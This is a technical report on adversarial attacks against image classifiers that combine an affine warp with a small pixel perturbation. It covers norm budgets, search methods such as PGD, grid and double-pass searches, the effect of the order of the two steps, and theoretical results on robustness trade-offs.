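# Adversarial images that combine an affine warp with a small pixel perturbation

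## What a combined attack is and how it differs from a pixel attack

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still see the same object. Most research on adversarial examples concerns small changes to the values of individual pixels. In a combined attack, the attacker first rotates, shifts, scales or shears the image slightly, and then makes the small pixel change.

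The warp matters because researchers have designed and tested many defences only against small pixel changes. A photograph rotated by one degree looks almost the same as the original, but the two differ greatly when compared pixel by pixel, so a result about small pixel changes does not apply to the rotated photograph.

### Pixel perturbations and norm balls

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) gives two conditions for an adversarial example x' of an image x. The classifier must assign x' a different label from x, and x' must look similar to x. Defining similarity precisely would require a formal account of human perception, so the field mostly settled on a distance between pixel values instead.

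An image can be represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. A pixel perturbation d is a list of the same length, and the altered image is x' = x + d. The L_infinity norm of d is the largest change to any single value. The L_2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same L_2 norm as small changes to many. All images within a distance ε of x form the norm ball around x, and ε is the attacker's budget.

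*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) gives 8/255 as the typical L_infinity budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes, and 0.3 for MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits. Image files usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is eight steps, or about 3% of the range. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, still describes 8/255 as common where the attacker has full access to the model. It gives 16/255 or 32/255 as typical for transfer, where an image made on one model has to fool another.

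The standard way to find a harmful d is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse, and works out for each pixel which direction of change would raise it. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, write one step as

x_next = P( x_now + α · sign(∇L(x_now, y)) )

where y is the correct label, α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and P moves any pixel that has overshot back inside the norm ball. Adversarial training turns the same procedure into a defence. At each training step the developer runs PGD on the training images and then adjusts the network to classify the results correctly. A norm-trained model is one that has gone through this for perturbations from a norm ball. Its robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly after a given attack. Since PGD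 is a search and can miss, a measured robust accuracy may be too high, and it cannot be too low for the set of images that the attacker may use.

### Affine warps

An affine warp moves pixel positions according to six numbers, arranged in a matrix of two rows and three columns. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, used this form in a network component that can crop and straighten its own input, and authors of attacks later took it over. For each position (u, v) in the new image, measured from the centre, the matrix gives the position in the old image from which to take the colour:

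u_old = m11·u + m12·v + m13

v_old = m21·u + m22·v + m23

The last column of the 2×3 affine matrix shifts the image, and the other four entries rotate, scale and shear it. The rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) leave the image unchanged, while a rotation by an angle θ has the rows (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) and (sin θ, cos θ, 0). The matrix maps each pixel position in the new image back to a position in the old one, which ensures that every new pixel receives a value.

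The old position usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then averages the four nearest pixels, giving closer ones more weight. For example, if the position lies exactly on a row, a quarter of the way from a pixel with value 0.2 to the next with value 0.8, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. This averaging blurs the image slightly. The new value changes smoothly enough with the warp's six numbers for an attacker to compute gradients through the formula.

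Some old positions lie outside the picture, such as at the corners after a rotation, and the warping software has to fill them. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.grid_sample*, a common warping routine, can use zeros (black), the nearest border value, or a mirror image of the picture. By default, it uses bilinear interpolation and fills with zeros. Engstrom and colleagues also filled with black in their main experiments, so the classifiers might have failed only because part of the object had left the frame. To check, they placed the images on a larger black canvas so that a warp pushed nothing out. The accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier trained on such images still fell from 91.81% to 6.55% under the worst rotation and shift they found.

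The filling can still affect how a model performs. Engstrom and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when they trained with black borders and tested with mirrored ones, or the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, point out that black corners make a warped CIFAR-10 image easy to detect, so a defence could in principle recognise the border instead of handling the warp.

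Budgets for warps vary much more than those for pixel perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image size (3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 for the larger ImageNet photographs). Jordan and colleagues allow 7.5 degrees and 3.2 pixels on CIFAR-10. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, instead limit how far each of the six matrix entries may depart from the matrix that leaves the image unchanged, which is convenient for optimisation but hard to picture. Their limit for CIFAR-10 is 1.0, which by itself would let the four left-hand entries all be zero and turn the whole picture into a single colour. In practice they control the strength of the attack through the number of search steps. Two results on "small warps" may therefore concern quite different warps, so the budget needs checking each time.

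A flow warp is more flexible than an affine warp because each pixel has its own displacement. Describing one for a CIFAR-10 image takes 2,048 numbers instead of six. Flow budgets are usually tight. Zhang and Wang suggest about 1% of the image size, or 0.3 pixel on CIFAR-10. Jordan and colleagues note that a 5-degree rotation can be within an affine budget and still move pixels near the border further than a flow budget allows. So although every affine warp is mathematically a flow warp, tests with one type do not replace tests with the other.

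### The combined attack

Write T_A(x) for the image x after a warp with matrix A and interpolation. The combined attack produces

x' = T_A(x) + d

with one limit on A, say 30 degrees and 3 pixels, and a separate limit on d, say 8/255 in the L_infinity norm. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Zhang and Wang use the same formula with a flow warp in place of the affine one, and they state the detail on which everything else depends: the budget for d runs from the warped image, not from the original.

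*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting set of allowed images for rotations and shifts. The attacker may use any image within a norm ball of radius ε around any permitted warp of x, whereas an ordinary pixel attack is limited to the ball around x itself. The balls around nearly identical warps overlap, so together they resemble a thin, curved layer that follows the warped images through the space of all images, with the original ball as a small patch of it.

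Jordan and colleagues found that the order of the two steps had no significant effect on the strength of their attacks. In theory the order matters, because a warp applied after the pixel perturbation would move the perturbation, and interpolation would average it across neighbouring pixels.

The idea dates from 2017. Engstrom and colleagues credit a personal communication from Tramèr and Boneh, who rotated an image slightly, flipped a few random pixels and added an L_infinity perturbation. According to this account, such spatial changes worked against both ordinary models and models trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues give no angle, budget or success rate, so the communication documents the idea's origin but is of little use as evidence. They then tested their own version, which combined PGD with rotations and shifts. Much of the direct work since then was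 done in the next few years on small convolutional networks, a type that was then standard for images.

*NAPPure* (2025), a paper on cleaning adversarial images before classification, generalises the definition. It writes any attack as a function f(x, ε) of the image and some parameters ε, which here are the numbers that describe the change, not a radius. The parameters may take only values that preserve the meaning of the image. Adding a pixel perturbation is the special case f(x, ε) = x + ε. In a combined attack, the parameters are the six matrix entries together with d. Preserving meaning is the underlying requirement in all these definitions, and limits in degrees, pixels or norms are stand-ins for it. Whether they are good stand-ins depends on how visible the changes are.

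### Why a warp leaves the norm ball

If an image has a sharp vertical edge, with pixel values of 0.25 on the left and 0.75 on the right, moving the image sideways by one pixel changes the pixels in the column next to the edge by 0.5. That is about 16 times a budget of 8/255 (roughly 0.031).

A smaller shift changes them less. With bilinear interpolation, a shift of up to one pixel straight across an edge changes them by the contrast times the shift. This is a special case of a formula that Jordan and colleagues derive for flow warps. If the contrast is 0.5, keeping the change within 8/255, or about 0.031, limits the shift to 0.031 / 0.5, or about 0.06 pixel. The 3 pixels that Engstrom and colleagues allow are almost 50 times that.

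Rotations behave the same way, except that pixels farther from the centre move farther. In an image 224 pixels wide, the middle of each side is 112 pixels from the centre. One degree is about 0.0175 radian, so a one-degree rotation moves a pixel there by 112 × 0.0175, or about 2 pixels. If such an edge runs across the direction of movement there, the largest rotation that fits the budget is about 0.03 degree.

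A small shift can also produce a large L_2 distance. If an idealised MNIST digit, a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall on a black background, moves one pixel to the side, twenty pixels turn from white to black and twenty from black to white. The L_2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, while Tramèr and Boneh use an L_2 budget of 2 for MNIST.

Norm balls of any size are the wrong shape for covering warps, because a ball large enough to contain them also contains images that no classifier could be expected to recognize. For the edge above, the ball would need an L_infinity radius of 0.5, which also lets the attacker turn every pixel mid-grey and erase the picture.

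By the same arithmetic, a short shift changes almost nothing in a patch of nearly uniform colour, because each pixel receives the value of a similar neighbour. The pixel budget allows larger changes there than the warp does, while the warp allows larger changes at edges. Jordan and colleagues prove for flow warps that, if an image has both kinds of area, combining the two attacks can always produce altered versions that neither can produce alone. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) has a similar theorem for pixel perturbations combined with a change in the brightness of the whole image.

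### Union, split-budget and full-budget attacks

Researchers have tested warps and pixel perturbations together under three different rules. Take budgets of 30 degrees, 3 pixels and 8/255.

In a union attack, the attacker can either warp each image, rotating it by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to 3 pixels, or add a pixel perturbation of up to 8/255, but not both. Tramèr and Boneh define the error rate for this attack as the error when the attacker always picks whichever of the two is worse for the classifier.

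A split-budget attack combines a warp and a pixel perturbation, each at reduced strength. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use a share β of the warp budget and the remaining share, 1 − β, of the pixel budget. With β at one half, the attacker can rotate the image by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and change each pixel value by up to 4/255. A full-budget attack allows up to 30 degrees, 3 pixels and 8/255 at once. In this report, "combined attack" means a full-budget attack unless stated otherwise.

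Rowe and colleagues object that splitting the budget limits the attacker unreasonably, since a real attacker could use both the warp and the pixel perturbation in full. This seems right as a description of a threat. The split is still useful in experiments because it separates the effect of mixing two kinds of change from the effect of allowing more change. If a split-budget attack beats a union attack, the advantage must come from the mixing.

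Each of these sets contains the one before it. A split with β at 0 or 1 is one of the two choices in a union attack, and every split falls within the full budgets. True robust accuracy therefore stays the same or falls from union to split to full budget. A good score against a union attack is weak evidence of robustness to a full-budget attack, and papers that claim robustness to "multiple perturbations" often mean the union.

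The word "affine" has two meanings in this literature. Tramèr and Boneh call their split-budget version an "affine" attack because its weights, β and 1 − β, add up to one, which mathematicians call an affine combination. They use the word even when the attack mixes two kinds of pixel noise and involves no geometry. Sun and colleagues use "affine" in the geometric sense, for the map with six numbers. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) also uses the geometric sense and compares such maps with perspective maps, which have eight numbers. Rowe and colleagues use both senses in the same paper. A search for "affine attack" will turn up both, and readers can tell which one an author means only from the definition of the allowed set.

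## How the warp and the pixel perturbation are found

The attacker needs the warp matrix A and the pixel perturbation d that together raise the classifier's loss the most. No formula gives this pair, so the attacker has to search for it.

### Trying warps one at a time

The most thorough method puts one search inside another. For each image, the attacker

1. chooses a warp within the budget, from a fixed grid or at random;
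2. warps the original image and runs PGD from the warped image;
3. notes the final loss and whether the classifier gives a wrong label;
4. repeats this for the other warps and keeps the result that is worst for the classifier.

For their combined attack, Engstrom and colleagues tried both random warps and a grid of 775 warps, made by combining five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles. On CIFAR-10, the grid's angles are spaced 2 degrees apart and its shifts 1.5 pixels apart.

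Each PGD step needs one gradient of the loss, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. At 20 steps per warp, as in Zhang and Wang's tests, the full grid takes 775 × 20 = 15,500 gradient evaluations per image, while ten random warps take 200. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the totals are 155 million and 2 million. The attacker can stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label, so only images that resist every warp need the full number of evaluations.

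The grid covers only three numbers, but a full affine warp has six. Trying five values for each would give 15,625 warps and take 312,500 gradient evaluations per image. Tests that include scaling and shearing therefore have to use random warps or gradients.

A method that needs less computation finds the most harmful warp first, without PGD, and then makes the pixel perturbation once. With Engstrom's grid, this takes 775 forward runs and 20 gradient evaluations. However, the warp with the highest loss on its own may not combine best with PGD. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) use this approach in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*. Their warp search tries 125 combinations of angle and shift, keeps the one with the highest loss and passes the warped image to the next attack. In their opening example, a warp followed by a single-step pixel attack had a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble that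 kept the better of the two attacks. Some gain was to be expected, because the ensemble is a union attack and never combines the two.

The inner search can also miss the strongest pixel perturbation. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for L_infinity perturbations, but AutoAttack, a fixed set of four pixel attacks, is stronger. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) tested both on a norm-trained CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy was 53.5% after 20 steps of PGD and 49.2% after AutoAttack. They still used PGD inside their combined attacks to save time. Accuracies reported for combined attacks may therefore be a few points too high, even where the search over warps was good.

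### Why gradients fail on rotations and shifts

Interpolation lets an attacker compute gradients for the angle and the shifts, so the attacker can try a gradient search over warps instead of searching the full grid. Engstrom and colleagues tested this with 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter's range, so the search could in principle cross the whole range twice. They compared it with the worst of ten random warps and with the full grid. The table gives the percentage of test images that the classifier still labelled correctly, without any pixel perturbation.

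| Model | Unaltered images | Gradient search | Worst of ten | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on random warps | 90.02 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.92 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, trained on random warps | 65.96 | 66.05 | 50.62 | 32.90 |

The gradient search was the weakest of the three on every model. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, ten random guesses lowered accuracy far more than 200 gradient steps did, with a small fraction of the computation. On the ImageNet model trained on random warps, the gradient search left accuracy slightly higher than on the unaltered images. A complete search could not raise accuracy, because the permitted warps include leaving the image unchanged.

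To see what went wrong, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the sideways shift. The plots have many local maxima with low loss. A gradient search climbs the nearest one and stops, although a much higher one may be a few degrees away. The MNIST plots have fewer of these maxima but large flat areas, where the gradient gives little direction. The angles that fool a classifier also tend to lie in separate intervals, with harmless angles between them. For pixel perturbations, however, earlier experiments found that PGD reaches maxima with similar losses from different starting points, so it matters little which one it finds.

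Random sampling avoids the local maxima but can miss rare failures. If a share q of the permitted warps fools the classifier on some image, the chance that k random warps all fail to fool it is (1 − q)^k. For ten warps, this chance is about 11% if q is 20%, and about 90% if q is 1%. In the second case, the attacker needs about 300 warps to bring it below 5%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a small number of harmful warps, but a significant fraction were misclassified under 20% or more of the warps in the grid.

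This makes the worst of ten a poor test for defences that have removed most of the harmful warps. On the CIFAR-10 model trained on random warps, it overstates accuracy by 21 points compared with the grid. The problem should be smaller in a combined attack. Any warp that fools the classifier on its own still does so with d = 0, and PGD makes other warps harmful too, so q can only rise.

Even the grid figures are upper limits on robust accuracy. The ImageNet grid uses only five values between −24 and 24 pixels, spaced 12 pixels apart, so it skips most of the permitted shifts. The figures also date from 2017 and come from convolutional networks of that time, so the gaps between the three searches may differ on current models.

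Hsiung and colleagues later found that gradient search beat a grid, with less computation, when the attacker could change hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and the angle of rotation. With K values for each of these five quantities, the grid has K^5 points, so it must be coarse to be practical. Their gradient search handled one quantity at a time, with ten steps from each of five starting points. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier results, because four of the five quantities were colour changes, and the rotation was limited to 10 degrees with no shift. It is better evidence that large grids need too much computation than that gradients work well for rotations and shifts.

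### Gradients on flow warps and the double-pass algorithm

A grid is out of the question for a flow warp, which has 2,048 numbers on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Wang used gradients and found them effective. Their search starts from a random flow within the budget and updates the displacement w of each pixel by

w_next = P( w_now + α · g / |g| )

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel's displacement, |g| is its length, α is the step size and P shortens any displacement that exceeds the budget. Dividing by the length gives every pixel a step of the same size in its own direction, which plays the part of the sign function in ordinary PGD. At each step the attacker adds up the displacements and warps the original image afresh. Warping the already warped image again and again would blur it.

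With 20 steps and a budget of 0.3 pixel, this search reduced a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1%. It also greatly reduced the accuracy of norm-trained models.

The size of the movement probably accounts for much of the difference from Engstrom's result. Under bilinear interpolation, the gradient for a displacement depends only on the four pixels around the current position. If the position can move at most 0.3 pixel, those four pixels usually determine most of the values it can reach. A 3-pixel shift crosses several pixels that did not affect the gradient. The two findings are therefore compatible, but Engstrom's is better tested, because the grid could reveal what the gradient search had missed and nobody can check a flow search in this way. A flow search can have missed very little when its result is 0.1%, but it could have missed a lot when its result is 50% on a defended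 model.

For the combined attack, Zhang and Wang update the flow and the pixel perturbation in turn. They call this the double-pass algorithm:

1. Start with a random flow w and a random perturbation d, each within its budget.
2. Form the image T_w(x) + d, where T_w is the warp by the flow w. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to w, take one step and bring w back within its budget.
3. Form the image again with the new w. Compute the gradient with respect to d, take one sign step as in PGD and bring d back within its budget.
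4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return the final image T_w(x) + d.

Each round uses two gradient evaluations, so 20 rounds use 40 per image, compared with 15,500 for the nested search over the grid. The attacker computes the pixel gradient in a second pass because changing the flow moves the image content, and a gradient computed before that change would apply to the previous image.

Zhang and Wang also tried a single pass, which updates both the warp and the pixel perturbation from the same gradient computation, and a simple cascade of two separate attacks. They compared these by training models with them, so the comparison is indirect evidence of the attacks' strength. Hsiung and colleagues tested this more directly by combining a hue change, a rotation and an L_infinity perturbation against a norm-trained CIFAR-10 model. Optimising the three one after another fooled the model on 78.4% of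 the images it had first classified correctly, compared with 54.7% for optimising them simultaneously. They suspect that the larger number of variables makes the simultaneous search harder.

The double-pass algorithm would also run on the six numbers of an affine warp, but its first pass would then run into the local maxima that made Engstrom's gradient search fail. Starting that pass from many different warps is a sensible remedy, but it brings back part of the nested search's computation.

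Sun and colleagues instead add a flow to the affine map, so that each pixel's old position is its affine position plus its own small displacement. They update all the parameters together by gradient, with different step sizes for the affine part and the flow. They claim that the flow makes the loss surface much smoother than it is for rotation and shift alone. Their evidence is a set of plots of the loss around the start and end of the search. These plots show only a small slice of a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, nearly all of which belong to the flow, so the poor landscape of the affine part could remain and barely show. Comparing the affine part with a grid search would test the claim more directly.

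### What the order of the two steps does

The attacker can also add the pixel perturbation first and then warp the result, which gives x' = T_A(x + d). For an L_infinity budget and bilinear interpolation, the usual order can produce every image that this order can. This follows from a short argument that is this report's own, not taken from the cited papers.

For a fixed warp, the weights in bilinear interpolation do not depend on the pixel values. Warping a sum therefore gives the sum of the two warped parts:

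T_A(x + d) = T_A(x) + T_A(d)

The interpolation weights are never negative and add up to 1, or to less where black filling contributes. If no value in d is larger than ε in size, no sum of those values with these weights is either, so T_A(d) is itself a permitted pixel perturbation. The perturb-then-warp image is the warped image T_A(x) plus T_A(d), and its pixel values stay between 0 and 1 because they are weighted sums of values in that range. Warp-then-perturb can therefore produce every perturb-then-warp image, so true robust accuracy against warp-then-perturb is the same or lower. The argument also holds for flow warps, because it relies only on the interpolation.

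The reverse does not hold in general. Suppose the warp shifts the image by half a pixel, so that each new value is the average of two neighbours. A pattern of alternating +ε and −ε added before the warp then averages to zero, so an attacker can put this pattern into the shifted image only by adding it afterwards. Likewise, an attacker can change the black corners that a rotation leaves only by perturbing after the warp.

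The argument can fail for an L_2 budget. A warp that doubles the image's width and height spreads a perturbed patch over four times as many pixels. The sum of the squared changes roughly quadruples, so the L_2 norm roughly doubles and may exceed the budget. The argument also fails for an L_infinity budget when the interpolation method has negative weights, as bicubic interpolation does.

Zhang and Wang trained one model on each order and attacked both models with both orders, so their results allow a check. They call the reverse order "pixel-spatial" and leave its derivation to a supplement. The check assumes the natural reading, T(x + d), with d measured from the original image.

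| Model | Accuracy after warp-then-perturb | Accuracy after perturb-then-warp |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on warp-then-perturb | 53.1% | 48.5% |
| Trained on perturb-then-warp | 59.8% | 62.1% |

The second model's results fit the derivation, but on the first model the supposedly weaker order lowered accuracy more. Every image that the weaker order found was also available to the stronger one, so a complete search with the stronger order would have left accuracy at 48.5% at most. The search actually used missed successful attacks on at least 4.6% of the test images. Each model also did better against the order on which it was trained, perhaps because training taught it to resist that particular search more than the underlying set of images.

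Another result in the same paper supports incomplete search as the explanation. Against the first model, PGD on the pixels alone left 64.0% accuracy after 20 steps and 52.7% after 100. The combined attack left 53.1% after 20 steps. It could have used every image available to the pixel attack, so a complete search would have left at most 52.7%.

Hsiung and colleagues compared the two orders on ImageNet, with rotations of up to 10 degrees and an L_infinity budget of 4/255. Against a norm-trained model, rotating first succeeded on 60.6% of the correctly classified images and perturbing first on 52.5%. The direction of this gap agrees with the derivation, but their method also contributes to its size because it finishes each change before starting the next. When the pixel perturbation comes first, PGD chooses it for the unrotated image, and the rotation then moves and blurs it. Optimising d while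 accounting for the rotation could narrow the gap. This may partly explain why Jordan and colleagues saw no significant effect of order in their attacks.

Under an L_infinity budget and bilinear interpolation, successes from the weaker order are also valid for the stronger one, so an evaluator can run the attack in both orders and count an image as fooled if either succeeds.

### Automated searches over sequences of attacks

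A warp and a pixel perturbation can be applied in only two orders, so an attacker can try both. Hsiung and colleagues use gradients to choose among the 720 possible orders of six changes: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and an L_infinity perturbation. They keep a table of weights with one row for each position and one column for each kind of change. At every position they blend the results of all six changes using the weights, which gives an image whose loss varies smoothly with the table. They adjust the weights to raise the loss, rescale them so that each row and column adds up to one, then take the best single sequence from the table. On a norm-trained CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 10.8% with random orders and 3.7% with the learned orders.

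Mao and colleagues automate the choice of attacks as well as their order. They search with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of attack sequences, recombines and alters them, and selects those that leave the model with low accuracy and take little computation. In the searches under a norm limit, they project the total change back into the norm ball between attacks. This would undo most of a warp, so warps appear only in a separate "unrestricted" search. That search chooses from 17 corruptions (such as fog and blur), a rotation-and-shift attack, and SPSA, a pixel attack that estimates gradients from pairs of queries.

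Mao and colleagues tested the unrestricted sequences on two defended models that distinguish birds from bicycles. Both models were nearly 100% accurate against each change on its own, but the sequences reduced their accuracy to around zero. The most effective sequence applied fog twice and then the pixel attack, with no warp. Of the five strong sequences they illustrate, one begins with a warp, and all five end with the pixel attack. The experiment is good evidence that defences against separate changes can fail against sequences, but much weaker evidence that warps are the most harmful first step.

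Under a norm limit the gains were small, up to 1% over AutoAttack according to *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). The paper's own method fits the attack to the particular defence and found 3% to 50% more adversarial examples on ten models. *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (2022) adds a local search to NSGA-II and saves computation by testing on the whole dataset only in a second stage.

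Researchers still use the same genetic algorithm in 2026. *TESTNAV* (2026) applies it to combinations of four perturbation types, such as blur and noise, at six levels each, and looks for settings that cause severe failures while keeping the input close to the original. *OASIS* (2026) uses it to build chains of attacks on text classifiers. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured an automated search that combines affine warps with PGD, so the nearest evidence is still from Mao (2020) and Hsiung (2022).

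## What theory says about combining warps and pixel perturbations

One can calculate exactly how much a warp and a pixel perturbation together harm a linear classifier, the simplest kind of model. The main theorems about other models date from 2019 to 2022 and concern artificial data with a very simple structure.

### The margin of a linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. A positive total means one class and a negative total means the other. If the correct label y is +1 or −1, the margin of an image x is

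m(x) = y · (w·x + c)

where w is the list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the pixels and c is the constant. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, and the attacker has to push it below zero.

A combined attack turns x into T_A(x) + d, and the weighted sum splits into w·T_A(x) + w·d. The best d therefore does not depend on the warp. It changes every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by ε·||w||_1, where the L_1 norm ||w||_1 is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The lowest margin within the attacker's reach is

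[ lowest m(T_A(x)) over all permitted A ] − ε·||w||_1

With full budgets, the total loss of margin is thus exactly the worst warp's loss plus the pixel perturbation's loss. In an invented example, an image has a margin of 5, the worst warp reduces it by 3, and the pixel perturbation reduces it by 0.03 × 100 = 3. Either attack alone leaves a margin of 2, while both together leave −1. A union attack reduces the margin by only the larger of the two losses.

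On a linear classifier, therefore, finding the most harmful warp first and then making the pixel perturbation once always gives the most harmful pair. The one complication is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A black pixel cannot become darker, so d may change the classifier's score by less than ε·||w||_1, and the shortfall depends on the warped image.

Even if the attacks' margin losses add up, their accuracy losses may not. Accuracy under attack is the share of images whose margin is larger than the loss, so the drop in accuracy depends on how margins are distributed across images. The next table uses invented margins and assumes that each attack reduces every image's margin by 1.

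| Margins of the images | Errors, warp alone | Errors, pixels alone | Errors, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 4 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Half at 0.5, half at 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An experiment in which the two accuracy losses roughly add up therefore neither confirms nor refutes that the margin losses do.

### A task with one strong feature and many weak ones

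Tramèr and Boneh study warps and pixel perturbations on an artificial task, adapted from one that Tsipras and colleagues designed for pixel attacks alone. Each "image" has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature, and n weak features arranged on a grid like pixels. The strong feature follows a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. Each weak feature has mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√n.

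With α = 2 and n = 200, η is about 0.14, so the sign of one weak feature matches the label only about 56% of the time. The sign of the weak features' sum matches it 97.7% of the time, as does the strong feature. A classifier can therefore do well using either the strong feature or the weak features together.

The pixel attack has an L_infinity budget of 2η, which is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from yη to −yη, so that the weak features resemble those of the other class. The attack hardly affects the strong feature when n is large.

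A warp attack moves the strong feature to one of N fixed positions. With shifts of up to 3 pixels each way, N is 7 × 7 = 49. A real shift moves all the pixels, but the weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them makes no difference and only the strong feature's position matters.

For α = 2, N = 49 and n ≥ 200, either attack alone is easy to resist. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an error rate of at most 8% under the pixel attack, and one that sums only the weak features outside the 49 positions has an error rate of at most 5% under the warp attack.

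### Why robustness to one attack nearly excludes robustness to the other

Theorem 2 of Tramèr and Boneh shows that for any classifier on this task, including a deep network, the average of the error rates under the two attacks is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), where the O(1/√N) term shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. A classifier that ignores the image and always answers +1 has an average error rate of 1/2, so for large N no classifier can do much better than that.

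The proof compares attacked images from the two classes:

1. On an image of class +1, the pixel attack lowers every weak feature by 2η. The strong feature still points to +1, while the weak features now point to −1.
2. On an image of class −1, the warp attack hides the strong feature among the weak ones and brings into its place a value typical of class +1. The value in the strong position now points to +1, while the weak features still point to −1.
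3. The two results have almost the same distribution but opposite correct labels, so a classifier that is usually right about one is usually wrong about the other.

The second step needs the most work because a warp can move values but not change them. When η is small, about 16% of weak features have a value above 1, so the 48 other positions contain seven or eight values that could be mistaken for the strong feature of class +1. The old strong value must also be hard to detect in its new position. Tramèr and Boneh prove that swapping it with the value at a randomly chosen position gives nearly the same distribution as an image with only weak features. The probability of any event differs by at most O(1/√N) between the two distributions. The same holds when the strong feature has the opposite sign, so the attacker can go from the real image to the "all weak" distribution, and from there to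 an image with the opposite strong feature.

The strong feature has to vary. If it were always exactly +1 or −1, a classifier could find it after any warp by looking for that value.

For α = 2 and N = 49, the average error rate is at least about 0.425, according to an estimate from 100,000 random samples. A classifier's accuracies under the pixel attack and the warp attack can therefore add up to at most 115%. A classifier with 92% accuracy under the pixel attack has at most about 23% under the warp attack. No classifier can exceed 57.5% accuracy under a union attack or under a full-budget combined attack, which allows the attacker more.

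### Splitting one budget between two attacks

Theorem 2 does not settle whether combining a warp and a pixel perturbation in one image does more harm than choosing one or the other. To isolate this effect, Tramèr and Boneh use the split-budget attack, which divides the budget between the two changes in shares β and 1 − β.

Claim 3 concerns two pixel perturbations with limits in different norms, such as L_infinity and L_1. On a linear classifier, a split-budget attack is no stronger than a union attack, whatever the data. If r1 and r2 each use a full budget, the mixture βr1 + (1 − β)r2 reduces the margin by the weighted average of their separate reductions, with weights β and 1 − β. This average cannot exceed the larger of the two reductions. The same holds for a model that behaves linearly throughout the two norm balls around the image.

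It can fail on other models. Tramèr and Boneh construct a classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature, in a version of the task where this feature is +1 or −1. An attacker with an L_1 budget of 3 can flip the sign, but changing the feature further has no effect on the classifier's output. This classifier's error rate against the union is at most 35%. A split-budget attacker can use a third of the L_1 budget to set the strong feature to zero and two thirds of the L_infinity budget to bring the average of the weak features to zero. Nothing in the image then depends on the label, so every classifier has an error rate of at least 50%.

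Theorem 4 gives the opposite result to Claim 3 when one of the attacks is a warp. The split-budget attack causes strictly more errors than the union attack for a linear classifier on the artificial task, provided that N is greater than 2, all weights are positive, and the strong feature has a larger weight than any weak one.

A mixture can succeed where either attack alone fails because a warp can do much of its harm with a small part of its budget. As an invented example, suppose that using a share β of the warp budget reduces the classifier's margin by 4√β, and using a share 1 − β of the pixel budget reduces it by 4(1 − β). Either attack alone reduces the margin by 4. With β = 0.25, the warp reduces it by 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the pixel perturbation by 4 × 0.75 = 3, for a total of 5. An image with a margin of 4.5 withstands either attack alone but is misclassified under the mixture. If the warp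 reduced the margin by 4β instead, every split would give a total of 4.

The proof in Appendix J uses an even more extreme case of this pattern. Let L = ε·||w||_1 be the amount by which the full pixel attack reduces the margin. Tramèr and Boneh construct an image with a margin of 1.1L, on which the most harmful warp swaps the strong feature with the first alternative position and also reduces the margin by L. Either full attack alone leaves a margin of 0.1L. The split-budget attacker needs only two of the N positions, the original one and that alternative, so a share β = 2/N of the budget is enough for the warp's full effect. The pixel attack uses the rest of the budget and reduces the margin by (1 − 2/N)L. The total reduction is (2 − 2/N)L, which exceeds 1.1L for every N ≥ 3. For N = 49 it is about 1.96L, close to the 2L of both full attacks combined.

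The theorem requires only one such image because the inequalities also hold for nearby images, so the task has a nonzero probability of producing an image that satisfies them. That probability may be tiny, and the theorem does not specify how large the advantage is.

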